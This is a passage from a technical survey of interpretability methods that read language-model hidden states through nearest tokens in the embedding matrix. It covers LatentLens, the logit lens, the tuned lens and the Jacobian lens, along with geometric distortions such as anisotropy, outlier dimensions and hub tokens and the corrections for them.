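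Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, tested the effect of vector length by shrinking the image vectors to 1% of their original length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text vectors, but the model became worse at understanding images. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the image vectors entering at a later layer. Its average benchmark score was 53.3 with entry at layer 5 and 51.3 with entry at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The first few layers therefore seem to do little useful processing of image vectors, which fits the idea that these vectors already suit the model's middle layers.

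This makes $W_E$ a questionable reference set for images. The row for "clocks" is the same in every context, while the hidden state for "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower represents a more specific use of the word. If an image vector resembles such a state, the nearest row of $W_E$ may describe it poorly or even be nonsense. However, LatentLens stored text states only from layer 1 upwards, so it never compared the rows of $W_E$ directly with middle-layer states. It did include states from layers 1 and 2, which were usually further from the early image vectors than the middle-layer states were.

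### Testing the comparison

LatentLens has a large reference set, and more candidates mean more chances of a good match. Its size explains little of the advantage, however. Krojer and colleagues repeated the search with random parts of the reference set on three of their models:

| Part of the reference set | Vectors judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
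| 100% | 71.6% |

The full set contains at most 20 hidden states for each of 26,862 tokens at each of eight layers, so 0.1% of it is at most about 4,300 vectors. The score is still 58% with this subset, which has far fewer vectors than $W_E$ has rows.

The content of the reference set may matter more than its size. All its words come from image captions, while $W_E$ also has rows for code, word fragments and many languages. LatentLens could also join fragments into whole words before the judge assessed them, such as "belfry" from "b", "elf" and "ry". A nearest-token list would show only "elf", which the judge would probably reject. A fairer comparison would limit the nearest-token search to tokens found in the captions and join fragments where possible.

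The generous criterion raises the scores of all three methods, since a single word for something on the other side of the picture is enough. Most accepted words were closer matches than that. In a breakdown of LatentLens results from ten models, 65% were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global.

The study offers two rough baselines for interpreting these percentages. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, LatentLens scored about 12% on OLMo with CLIP, a score that Krojer and colleagues describe as near-random, compared with about 72% after full training. The second baseline uses a projector trained to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. With this projector, LatentLens still scored about 38%, although its neighbours had nothing in common with those from the captioning model. The accepted words were a few generic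 ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

A list can therefore pass fairly often without being specific to the patch, and 38% is higher than the nearest-token readout's average. LatentLens scores well above both baselines on this model. The nearest-token result is harder to interpret because both baselines used LatentLens. A better test would give the judge lists from other images and count how often it accepted them.

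Retraining the same captioning model with a different random seed barely changed its score, but on average only 2.5 of the five LatentLens words for a patch stayed the same. The five words are therefore one of several acceptable descriptions of the patch, and which one appears depends partly on chance in training.

Fan and colleagues used a much stricter test of the nearest-token readout, which they call EmbedLens. They used photographs in which people had boxed and labelled objects, and checked whether an object's label appeared among the five tokens nearest to each image vector inside its box. It did for about 2% of these vectors at the input and about 10% after layer 7. This test is probably too strict, because it rejects "fur" or "brown" for a patch of a dog. The 32% from the judge and the 2 to 10% from the labels measure different things, and neither is the true share of image vectors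 that the readout describes correctly.

Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the image vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B are nearly the same for every image. Two groups of these vectors had "igh" and "jav" as their nearest tokens, and others had punctuation or parts of words. Removing the largest group, about 30% of all image vectors, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of the remaining vectors lowered it to 50.1. Here the meaningless neighbours fairly reflected vectors that carried little information about the image.

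A useful image vector may need several words to describe it. In a small test with objects that each fit in a single patch, the model recognized six objects and also gave the right colour and number for five of them. A single nearest token could have expressed only one of these properties.

### Speech

With speech, the nearest tokens can again be checked against something known, the words the speaker said. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) finds the token nearest to each vector that enters the language model from the speech side, then checks whether that token transcribes the speech, translates it or writes its sounds in another script.

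*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines what happens inside models that both receive and produce speech. These models represent short stretches of sound as numbered units, which have their own vocabulary entries alongside those for text. In training, some words in a sentence appear as text and others as sound units. The models are trained only to predict what comes next, not to transcribe speech.

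The researchers tried to recover each spoken word from the hidden states at its sound units. They used the logit lens, a version of LatentLens with one averaged text state per word and layer, and a trained linear classifier. These are the results for a model based on Llama-3.2-3B:

| | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 short synthetic prompts | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
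| 2,100 natural recordings | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |

A word counted as recovered if it appeared among the top ten candidates at any of its positions and in any layer. That gives each word hundreds of chances, so the recovery rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 20 other words of similar frequency, which were recovered much less often. This is a better control than the image studies had.

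The words appeared mainly in the middle layers. In logit lens readings, text tokens had most of the probability from about layer 2 to layer 25, and sound units had most of it in the earlier and later layers. Checking only the nearest text token at the input or output could therefore miss a word that is readable in between.

The logit lens's mistakes fit the sounds heard so far, even when they look unrelated in meaning. While the model was processing "Pakistan", the lens first gave "pack", and for "kingdom" it first gave "king". It decoded "lime" as "lie" and sometimes as "line".

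The effect depended on how the model was trained. With the logit lens, the researchers recovered 48.8% of words from a model that started from a trained text model and learned from mixed sentences. They recovered 3.8% without the mixed sentences, and 2.2% with mixed sentences but random starting weights. Models with higher recovery rates also tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70), but Sternberg and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the models use the recovered words.

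Krojer and colleagues suggest extending LatentLens to models that reason in continuous vectors by passing a vector from one step to the next instead of writing a word. There would be no transcript to check such a vector against, so its neighbours would be about as hard to verify as those of a learned prompt.

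## How the geometry of the vectors can choose the neighbours

A nearest-token list depends on what a hidden state represents, but also on how the rows of $W_E$ are spread out and on features that all hidden states of a layer share. For example, the hidden states behind the repeated "scenery" in the film review probably shared a component that happened to point towards the row for that token. Several effects of this kind can put a token on the list, and because they have different causes, correcting for one can leave another in place. A correction can also remove information that the model uses.

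### A shared offset

Suppose that every vector in a model contains the same large component. In the toy example used earlier to compare similarity measures, the hidden state was (2, 1) and A was its nearest token by cosine. Adding (0, 10) to the hidden state and all three tokens leaves the distances between them unchanged, but not the angles:

| Token | Cosine, no offset | Offset in all vectors | Offset in the tokens only |
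|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.00** | 0.9964 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.9799 | **0.75** |
| C | 0.95 | **0.9987** | 0.56 |

When all four vectors include the offset, every cosine exceeds 0.97 and C replaces A as the nearest token. The vectors point almost straight up, and the order depends on how far each one tilts to the side. The hidden state tilts by 10.3 degrees, C by 7.4 and A by 5.4. Someone who saw only the cosines might conclude that all three tokens fit the hidden state very well.

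An offset $c$ in the token rows alone doesn't affect a ranking by dot product:

$$h \cdot (e_t + c) = h \cdot e_t + h \cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every token. In the example it adds 10 to each dot product, so the order is still B, C, A. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of each row, which the offset has changed, so A drops from first place to last. The softmax ignores a constant that all logits share, so in an untied model an offset common to all rows of $W_U$ doesn't affect the prediction error, however large it is. An offset in the hidden state adds $c \cdot e_t$ to the score instead. This term varies from token to token, so it can change the ranking under either measure.

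GPT-Neo, a family of open text generators with tied weights, has a large offset shared by the rows of its embedding table. The effect is visible in the dot products of a token's row with every row in the table. In GPT-2, the highest score nearly always belongs to the token itself, but in GPT-Neo it belonged to the longest row whatever the token, and the rows had high cosines with one another. Both rows in each dot product contained the offset, so rows with a large component along it scored well against everything. Subtracting the mean embedding restored normal behaviour.

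Other models may have a similar shared offset. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three models. This splits each matrix into perpendicular directions, and the square of each singular value is the rows' total squared length along that direction. The two largest singular values were 410 and 107 in Gemma-2-2B, 135 and 23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 22 and 11 in GPT-OSS-120B. The leading direction therefore has about 15 times as much squared length as the next one in Gemma, 35 times in Qwen and 4 times in GPT-OSS. A shared offset would produce this pattern, but so would a direction along which some rows are strongly positive and others strongly negative. The mean row would distinguish the two, but Miyashita doesn't report it.

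The tokens that score highest along Gemma's leading direction are words printed with the long s, such as "Monfieur". The top 20 have an average cosine of 0.88 with one another, so a hidden state close to one of them is close to many. When the same model processed an article on the Fourier transform, "Thefe" appeared in the middle layers, perhaps only because the hidden state had a component along this direction. Miyashita attributes the cluster to a large amount of digitized old text in the training data.

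Hidden states can also point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between hidden states of randomly chosen words. This average would be near 0 if the vectors pointed in all directions equally, but in the smallest GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy makes raw cosines hard to interpret. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average.

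These figures compare hidden states with one another, not with rows of $W_E$. Two hidden states can have a cosine of 0.99 with each other while both are nearly at right angles to every row. The effect of the shared direction on the readout depends on whether some rows point in that direction more than others do.

### A few dominant dimensions

Much of the anisotropy that Ethayarajh measured comes from very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per dimension:

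$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Their models included RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and XLNet, another language model from 2019. All had 768 dimensions. The table shows one of the two most anisotropic layers in each:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
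|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A dimension that adds the same amount to every cosine would raise the average without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the largest dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In BERT, the new cosines explained 99.9% of the variation at the input layer but less than 5% at layer 11, so a single dimension largely determined which tokens looked alike at that layer.

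The effect on the readout can be just as strong. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The other 767 dimensions together have a length of about 21, compared with 181 for the whole vector, so they can add at most 0.12 to the cosine with any row. Among tens of thousands of random rows, the one with the largest value in the dominant dimension, relative to its length, would gain about 0.15 from that dimension alone. The same few tokens would then lead the list at every position in any text.

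If the model hardly uses the dimension, readers can learn little from such a list about what the model computes. To test how much models use individual dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosine and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

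Results for newer models are more mixed. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for dimensions with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments and found between 4 and 38 per model. Setting these to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy hardly changed in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, as in GPT-2. Removing equally many random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

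In most of these models, the outlier dimensions favour common words. Without them, Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens over the 50,000 fragments, up from 7,504. When all the other dimensions were set to zero instead, it predicted only 195 different tokens, and " the" was the top prediction for 15,272 fragments. For the tokens they favour most, Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions together. A last-layer list full of words like "the" and "in" may therefore reflect a real tendency in the prediction, not only an accident of the geometry.

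Some extreme values occur only at particular positions. According to earlier work summarized by Macocco and colleagues, these "massive activations" reach about 1,000 times the average, affect at most about four dimensions in a typical model, and occur mostly in the middle layers at tokens such as punctuation marks. The same work links them to attention sinks, positions that receive most of an attention head's weight when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Timkey and van Schijndel had found a related pattern in GPT-2. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of hidden states from the first position of a text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other positions. The nearest tokens at the first position therefore probably depend very little on which word is there.

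### Hub tokens

Some tokens are near neighbours of many unrelated vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, count how many vectors have a given token among their ten nearest neighbours, and call the token a hub if the count is at least 100. If each token served as a query once and neighbours were evenly distributed, every token's count would be about ten.

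Hubs arise easily in high dimensions because distances become similar. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with random points. In 3 dimensions, the distances between points range from near zero upwards, but in 300 dimensions nearly all are around 25 and none is below 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but it is only slightly nearer than the others, so a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can be nearest to many points.

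With cosine similarity, the direction that the hidden states share takes the place of the centre. The average cosine of token $t$ with $N$ hidden states is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(h_j, e_t) = \frac{e_t}{\lVert e_t \rVert} \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{h_j}{\lVert h_j \rVert}$$

If the hidden states point in all directions equally, $m$ is close to zero and no token has an advantage. If they share a direction, the tokens whose rows point the same way have an advantage at every position. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.036, so an advantage of 0.15 is more than four standard deviations. Few other tokens could overcome it by resembling a particular hidden state.

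This would explain "scenery". If fine-tuning on review labels made the last layer's hidden states converge on a common vector, some token's vector had to be nearest to it. Decoding other reviews would test this. If "scenery" also ranked first for most of them, it would be a hub for the whole layer. If it appeared only for reviews with one label, the common vector would be specific to that label.

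Nielsen and colleagues measured hubs in five models for two comparisons related to the cosine between hidden states and token rows, but not for that cosine itself. One was the model's own prediction for 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections. In every model and collection, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 contexts. The main hubs were line breaks, commas and words like "the" and "and", and they were often correct. When Pythia's top prediction for contexts from its own training data was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens.

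They also compared the rows of each output matrix with one another. The table gives the number of hubs and the highest count for a single token:

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Highest count | Hubs, cosine similarity | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo-7B | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT-6.7B | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
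| Llama-3-8B | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

Under Euclidean distance, one OPT token is among the ten nearest neighbours of almost every token in the vocabulary. Cosine similarity reduces the largest number of neighbour lists that any one token appears in for all five models, but only OLMo has almost no hubs left. The remaining hubs are mostly junk tokens: padding and mask markers and a placeholder called "madeupword0000" in OPT, bits of program code in Mistral and Llama, and the fragments "neighb" and "disappe" in Pythia. These hubs show no clear relation to word frequency. Nielsen and colleagues tested only output matrices, but they expect similar results for embedding matrices.

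A common word that recurs among the nearest tokens at a late layer may be a reasonable prediction, but a junk token, such as a code fragment, that recurs beside unrelated texts is much more likely to result from the geometry of the vectors.

### Common words and rarely trained tokens

A token's frequency in the training data affects its row, and the mechanism differs between the two tables. For an output matrix, each training step changes the vector of token $t$ in proportion to

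$$\Delta w_t \;\propto\; \sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = t] - p_i(t)\right) h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the normalized final hidden state at position $i$, $y_i$ is the correct next token and $p_i(t)$ is the probability that the model gave to $t$. When $t$ is correct, the step moves its vector towards the hidden state. Otherwise it moves the vector away, by an amount that depends on how probable the model considered the token.

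If a token never comes next in the training text, its vector takes only the second kind of step, away from the hidden states. All such vectors move away from the same hidden states, so they tend to drift in a common direction until the model gives their tokens almost no probability. A vector that points in this direction will have a group of these tokens as its neighbours. The vectors of common words take many steps in both directions, and a good model has to give these words some probability in most contexts.

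In a separate input table, the prediction error changes only the rows of tokens that occur in the text. The row of an unused token keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalizes large weights. These rows may end up clustered near the centre of the table while the others move outwards. Euclidean distance then favours them, because a point near the centre is fairly close to everything. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a tiny, essentially random row counts as much as a well-trained one. Subtracting the mean can make this worse, because it leaves little but noise in a row near the centre.

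The weights alone can reveal some of these tokens. Miyashita used a score based on the singular value decomposition and found a Chinese string in GPT-OSS-120B that users had already reported as a glitch token, an entry that a model responds to strangely.

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compared many vectors inside GPT-2 small with its vocabulary and found that the closest tokens were often all very common or all very rare. This fits the idea of a frequency direction with common words at one end and neglected tokens at the other. He replaced such lists with the label "(high bias)" to make the tables easier to read, but noted that this probably hid some real matches. In one attention head, for example, the vectors for most words were closest to the word itself, so the label could easily have hidden a correct match for "The" or "a".

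Frequency also affects what counts as a high cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. The cosine within a pair fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled, after allowing for its number of senses, its part of speech and whether both uses had the same form. A 1,000-fold difference in frequency therefore corresponds to a difference in cosine of about 0.1. Ethayarajh likewise found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable hidden states. A fixed threshold, such as 0.5, would therefore tend to reject more good matches for common words than for rare ones.

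### When the scale of the coordinates is arbitrary

So far the vectors themselves were fixed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that training may not determine them well enough for their cosines to mean anything. They studied recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. If one multiplies a coordinate by 3 in every user vector and divides it by 3 in every item vector, all predictions stay the same. With a diagonal matrix $D$ for the scaling factors,

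$$(A D)(D^{-1} B^{\top}) = A B^{\top}$$

The cosines do change. In the toy example, the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (2, 3), and the vectors for tokens A, B and C become (1, 0.17), (4, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). Their dot products with the hidden state are still 2.5, 8 and 4.5, but their cosines are now 0.68, 0.55 and 0.79, so C has replaced A as the nearest token by cosine.

Whether training fixes the scale depends on its penalty for large values. If the penalty applies only to the product $AB^{\top}$, every choice of $D$ is equally good. Steck and colleagues construct a solution with equally good predictions in which each item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in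 meaning.

Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The argument applies directly to the output step of an untied transformer. Doubling one coordinate's gain and offset in the final normalization while halving that coordinate throughout $W_U$ leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between the normalized hidden state and the rows of $W_U$.

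One can't rescale the coordinates of $W_E$ as freely. Its rows enter the residual stream, where each normalization divides by a quantity that depends on all coordinates, so rescaling one coordinate would usually change the model's output. In a tied model, rescaling $W_U$ would also change the input. The nearest-token readout is therefore less exposed to this problem than a cosine lookup in a separate output matrix, but its cosines still may not measure similarity in meaning.

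Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault. If training forces all item vectors to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate would change those lengths, so the ambiguity disappears. Bouhsine's proof omits the case where stretching one coordinate compensates for shrinking another, but this can't preserve every item's length if there are many varied items. The reply does little to help the readout, however, because standard language models don't hold their embedding rows to length 1 during training, and Bouhsine concedes that dividing by length afterwards doesn't repair vectors trained with dot products.

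### How high a cosine chance can produce

Even without any of these distortions, luck sets a baseline for the best cosine. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the probability that its cosine with a fixed vector exceeds $s$ is at most $e^{-ds^2/2}$. With $V$ random rows, the expected number above $s$ is therefore at most $V e^{-ds^2/2}$, which falls to 1 at

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}$$

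The best cosine is unlikely to be much higher than this. For the smallest GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.17. It gives 0.16 for BERT-base and 0.10 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 256,000 tokens but 2,304 dimensions. The formula uses the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so halving GPT-2's vocabulary would lower the value by only about 0.005.

Published lists often include matches no closer than chance. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick multiplied BERT's embeddings by the weights of single attention heads and looked up the tokens nearest to the resulting vectors. These vectors are not hidden states, but the lookup uses the same table and measure. For "dog", one head gave "engine", "roman", "rome" and "html", with cosines of about 0.15, no higher than random rows would give. For "couch", another head gave "couch" at 0.23, "sofa"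 at 0.20, and then "lagoon" and a word fragment at 0.17. This list stops making sense at about the chance level.

The formula is only a rough guide, since real vectors depart from its assumptions. A shared offset raises all cosines, as in the example where the worst of three tokens still had 0.98. Real vectors also vary much more along some directions than others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, and both sets of vectors have mean zero and the same variances, their cosines vary about as much as those of random vectors in

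$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. With equal variances this is simply $d$. With an effective dimension of 100, the chance level for GPT-2's vocabulary would rise from 0.17 to about 0.47, and a match at 0.4 would be unremarkable. Hubs and clusters of similar rows complicate matters further, so it is safer to measure the chance level than to calculate it.

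### Corrections and what they remove

**Centering** subtracts the layer's average hidden state from each hidden state and the average row from each row. If the only distortion is an offset, this removes it. But centering also removes anything meaningful that the vectors share. The three toy tokens average about (2.17, 0.67) even without an added offset. Subtracting this average from all four vectors makes C the nearest token, with a cosine of 0.98, while A's cosine drops to 0.32. Three tokens are an extreme case, but the average of a real vocabulary may also carry meaning.

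The texts used to compute the average hidden state also matter. An average over a single film review would contain the component for films, and subtracting it could remove the topic from every list. Averaging over many kinds of text avoids this.

**Standardizing** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no dimension can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how well cosines between word vectors agreed with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs after standardizing and other adjustments. Standardizing helped in nearly all layers and was the most successful method overall. Centering alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary strongly around their means. Removing the seven directions of greatest variation failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped everywhere,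 though often less than standardizing, and it needs no sample of texts.

These tests compared averaged hidden states with one another, whereas the readout compares hidden states with the rows of $W_E$. The two have different means and standard deviations, and the study doesn't indicate whether to standardize them with one set of values or two. Standardizing also gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as the others, though they may contain mostly noise. The dominant dimensions can also affect the model's predictions. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed them in the Qwen model, it lost more than a third of its correct predictions. A correction that suppresses these dimensions may therefore hide that the model is about to produce "the".

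**Hub corrections** lower the score of tokens that are close to everything. Nielsen and colleagues list about a dozen, without testing them on language models. One of these is cross-domain similarity local scaling, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018 for matching words between languages. For a single hidden state, it ranks the tokens by

$$2\cos(h, e_t) - r(t)$$

where $r(t)$ is the average cosine between token $t$ and the hidden states nearest to it in a large sample. A token like "scenery" would have a high $r(t)$ and drop down the list. So would a token that many hidden states in the sample really do represent, such as a comma in the late layers or the main subject of a narrow set of texts.

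**Comparison with other vectors** leaves the hidden state unchanged and measures how unusual a match is. Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine of random word pairs from each result. In the readout, subtracting one number from every cosine wouldn't change the order of the tokens, but it would show whether a cosine of 0.6 is high for that layer. A baseline for each token does change the order:

$$z_t = \frac{\cos(h, e_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

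Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of token $t$'s cosine with hidden states from the same layer in unrelated texts. A hub has a high $\mu_t$, so it stands out only when its cosine is higher still. This score, too, penalizes tokens that apply to many texts, and it becomes unstable for tokens whose cosine hardly varies.

The comparison vectors should have the same distortions as the hidden states. Random vectors drawn uniformly from all directions match the chance formula but lack the shared offset and the dominant dimensions. Random vectors with the layer's own mean and variances reproduce more of both, and real hidden states from other texts reproduce them best. If the list for "doctor" contains "physician" and the lists for a thousand unrelated positions almost never do, the layer's general geometry is unlikely to be the reason. A token that appears in a third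 of those lists is little evidence about the word being examined. Printing the raw list next to the corrected one shows which entries depend on the correction.

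## Whether all layers share the coordinates of the embedding matrix

Correcting for hubs and offsets can't help if a layer represents "doctor" along a different direction from the row for "doctor" in $W_E$. The nearest-token readout assumes that this doesn't happen. The case for the assumption goes like this:

1. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the sum in place.
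2. The layers therefore share one set of coordinates, so a direction that stands for some content at one layer stands for the same content at the others.
3. The sum starts at a row of $W_E$, so these are the coordinates of the token vectors.
4. It therefore makes sense to compare a hidden state from any layer with the token vectors.

In models like GPT-2, each layer adds its output to a common sum. The layers still may not share coordinates, because a layer can add a vector that cancels the old representation and writes a new one in different coordinates.

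### A model with rotated layers

To write out the rotation argument from *interpreting GPT*, suppose $R_l$ is a rotation, different for each layer, and the model holds $R_l h^{(l)}$ where GPT-2 would hold $h^{(l)}$. Each layer undoes the rotation, computes what it would have computed anyway, and applies the next rotation. If the last layer leaves its output unrotated, the predictions are identical to GPT-2's. The cosine with a token's row, however, becomes

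$$\cos(R_l h, \, e_t) = \cos(h, \, R_l^{\top} e_t)$$

The lookup now effectively compares the original hidden state with a rotated row of the embedding matrix. If the rotation $R_l$ is random, that row points in a random direction and the nearest tokens are nonsense. The model has still lost no information, because anyone who knew $R_l$ could reverse the rotation.

A rotation of the coordinates breaks the readout only if it differs between layers. Apart from some details of the normalization, a developer could rotate $W_E$, $W_U$ and all the weights between them together without changing any cosine between a hidden state and a row. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with the point that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special status, although they later found that the basis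 is weakly privileged in practice. The lack of a privileged basis is not a problem for the readout, because the readout depends on angles and not on individual coordinates.

Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, rotating the whole state in one layer would require a large update. To replace $h$ with $R_l h$, the layer has to add $R_l h - h$. In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation turns a vector by nearly 90 degrees, so the added vector would be about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $h$. The penalty on large weights also discourages making the whole change in one layer. In a simplified case, a change of size 1 in a single layer incurs a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, but the same change spread evenly over ten layers incurs only $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

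Neither of these reasons rules out a slow rotation. If each layer turned a concept's direction by 2 degrees, always the same way, the direction would be at right angles to its original after 45 layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48. The reasons therefore support comparing neighbouring layers much more strongly than comparing layer 24 with the embedding matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) similarly argues that a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

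A change in what a vector represents can also look like a change of coordinates. "The current word is cat" and "the next word is cat" are different facts, and a model could represent each with its own direction, the same at every layer. A hidden state that moved from the first direction to the second would no longer be near " cat" in $W_E$, even though the coordinates had not changed. The near-zero cosine between a token's input and output vectors in the untied OLMo model is therefore not evidence that the coordinates rotate.

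To look for drift in Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and compared these matrices between layers. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With these removed, the matrices were steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. A slow change of coordinates would produce this pattern, but so would fixed coordinates if later layers added new content along directions that earlier layers barely used.

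### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for a change of coordinates. It puts an affine map, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, in front of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LN}(A_l h + b_l)\, W_U$$

Each layer gets its own map. Training adjusts the map to bring the lens's distribution $q_l$ closer to the model's final distribution $p$, with the model's own weights fixed:

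$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D(p \,\|\, q_l) \right]$$

The map is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model itself lacks. For a model the size of GPT-2 XL, $A_l$ has 2.56 million entries. Training a new output table for each layer would require about 80 million entries per table. Belrose and colleagues start from the identity map, which changes nothing, and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

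Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens had worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when the readout included the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues count this as a failure because they want predictions of the next token. In a tied model, however, it would support the nearest-token readout, since it means that the hidden state still resembles the current token's row in the embedding matrix.

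Rotated layers aren't needed to explain the logit lens's failure on GPT-Neo either. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the logit lens gives each token with the token's average probability in the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions were 4 to 5 bits apart. The corresponding difference between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. If the later layers add the same vector in every text, the logit lens omits it, which could cause such a bias even if every direction has the same meaning in all layers. The constant $b_l$ alone can correct this bias, without $A_l$.

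The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the models tested. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers too, with modestly worse predictions. The predictions worsened more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). The transfer between layers and the covariances are fairly good evidence that the format changes gradually and that distant layers differ.

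A trained map can rely on features that the model never uses, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most change the lens's output when the component along them is set to its average value. Then they made the same change in the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

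A second test, on Pythia 160M, checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way when a hidden state is altered. The researchers replaced the hidden state's component along the ten most important directions with the one from another text. The changes in the two outputs were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore uses directions that affect the model's prediction. These tests can't show whether its output reflects what the hidden state represents at that layer or predicts what later layers will compute from it.

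### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic. The lens uses the model's own derivatives, rather than a trained predictor, to determine how the later layers process a direction.

Suppose one adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $l$. The remaining layers pass this change on to the last hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $j$. For a small $\delta$, the effect is roughly linear:

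$$h_j^{(L)}\!\left(h_i^{(l)} + \delta\right) \approx h_j^{(L)}\!\left(h_i^{(l)}\right) + \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}\,\delta$$

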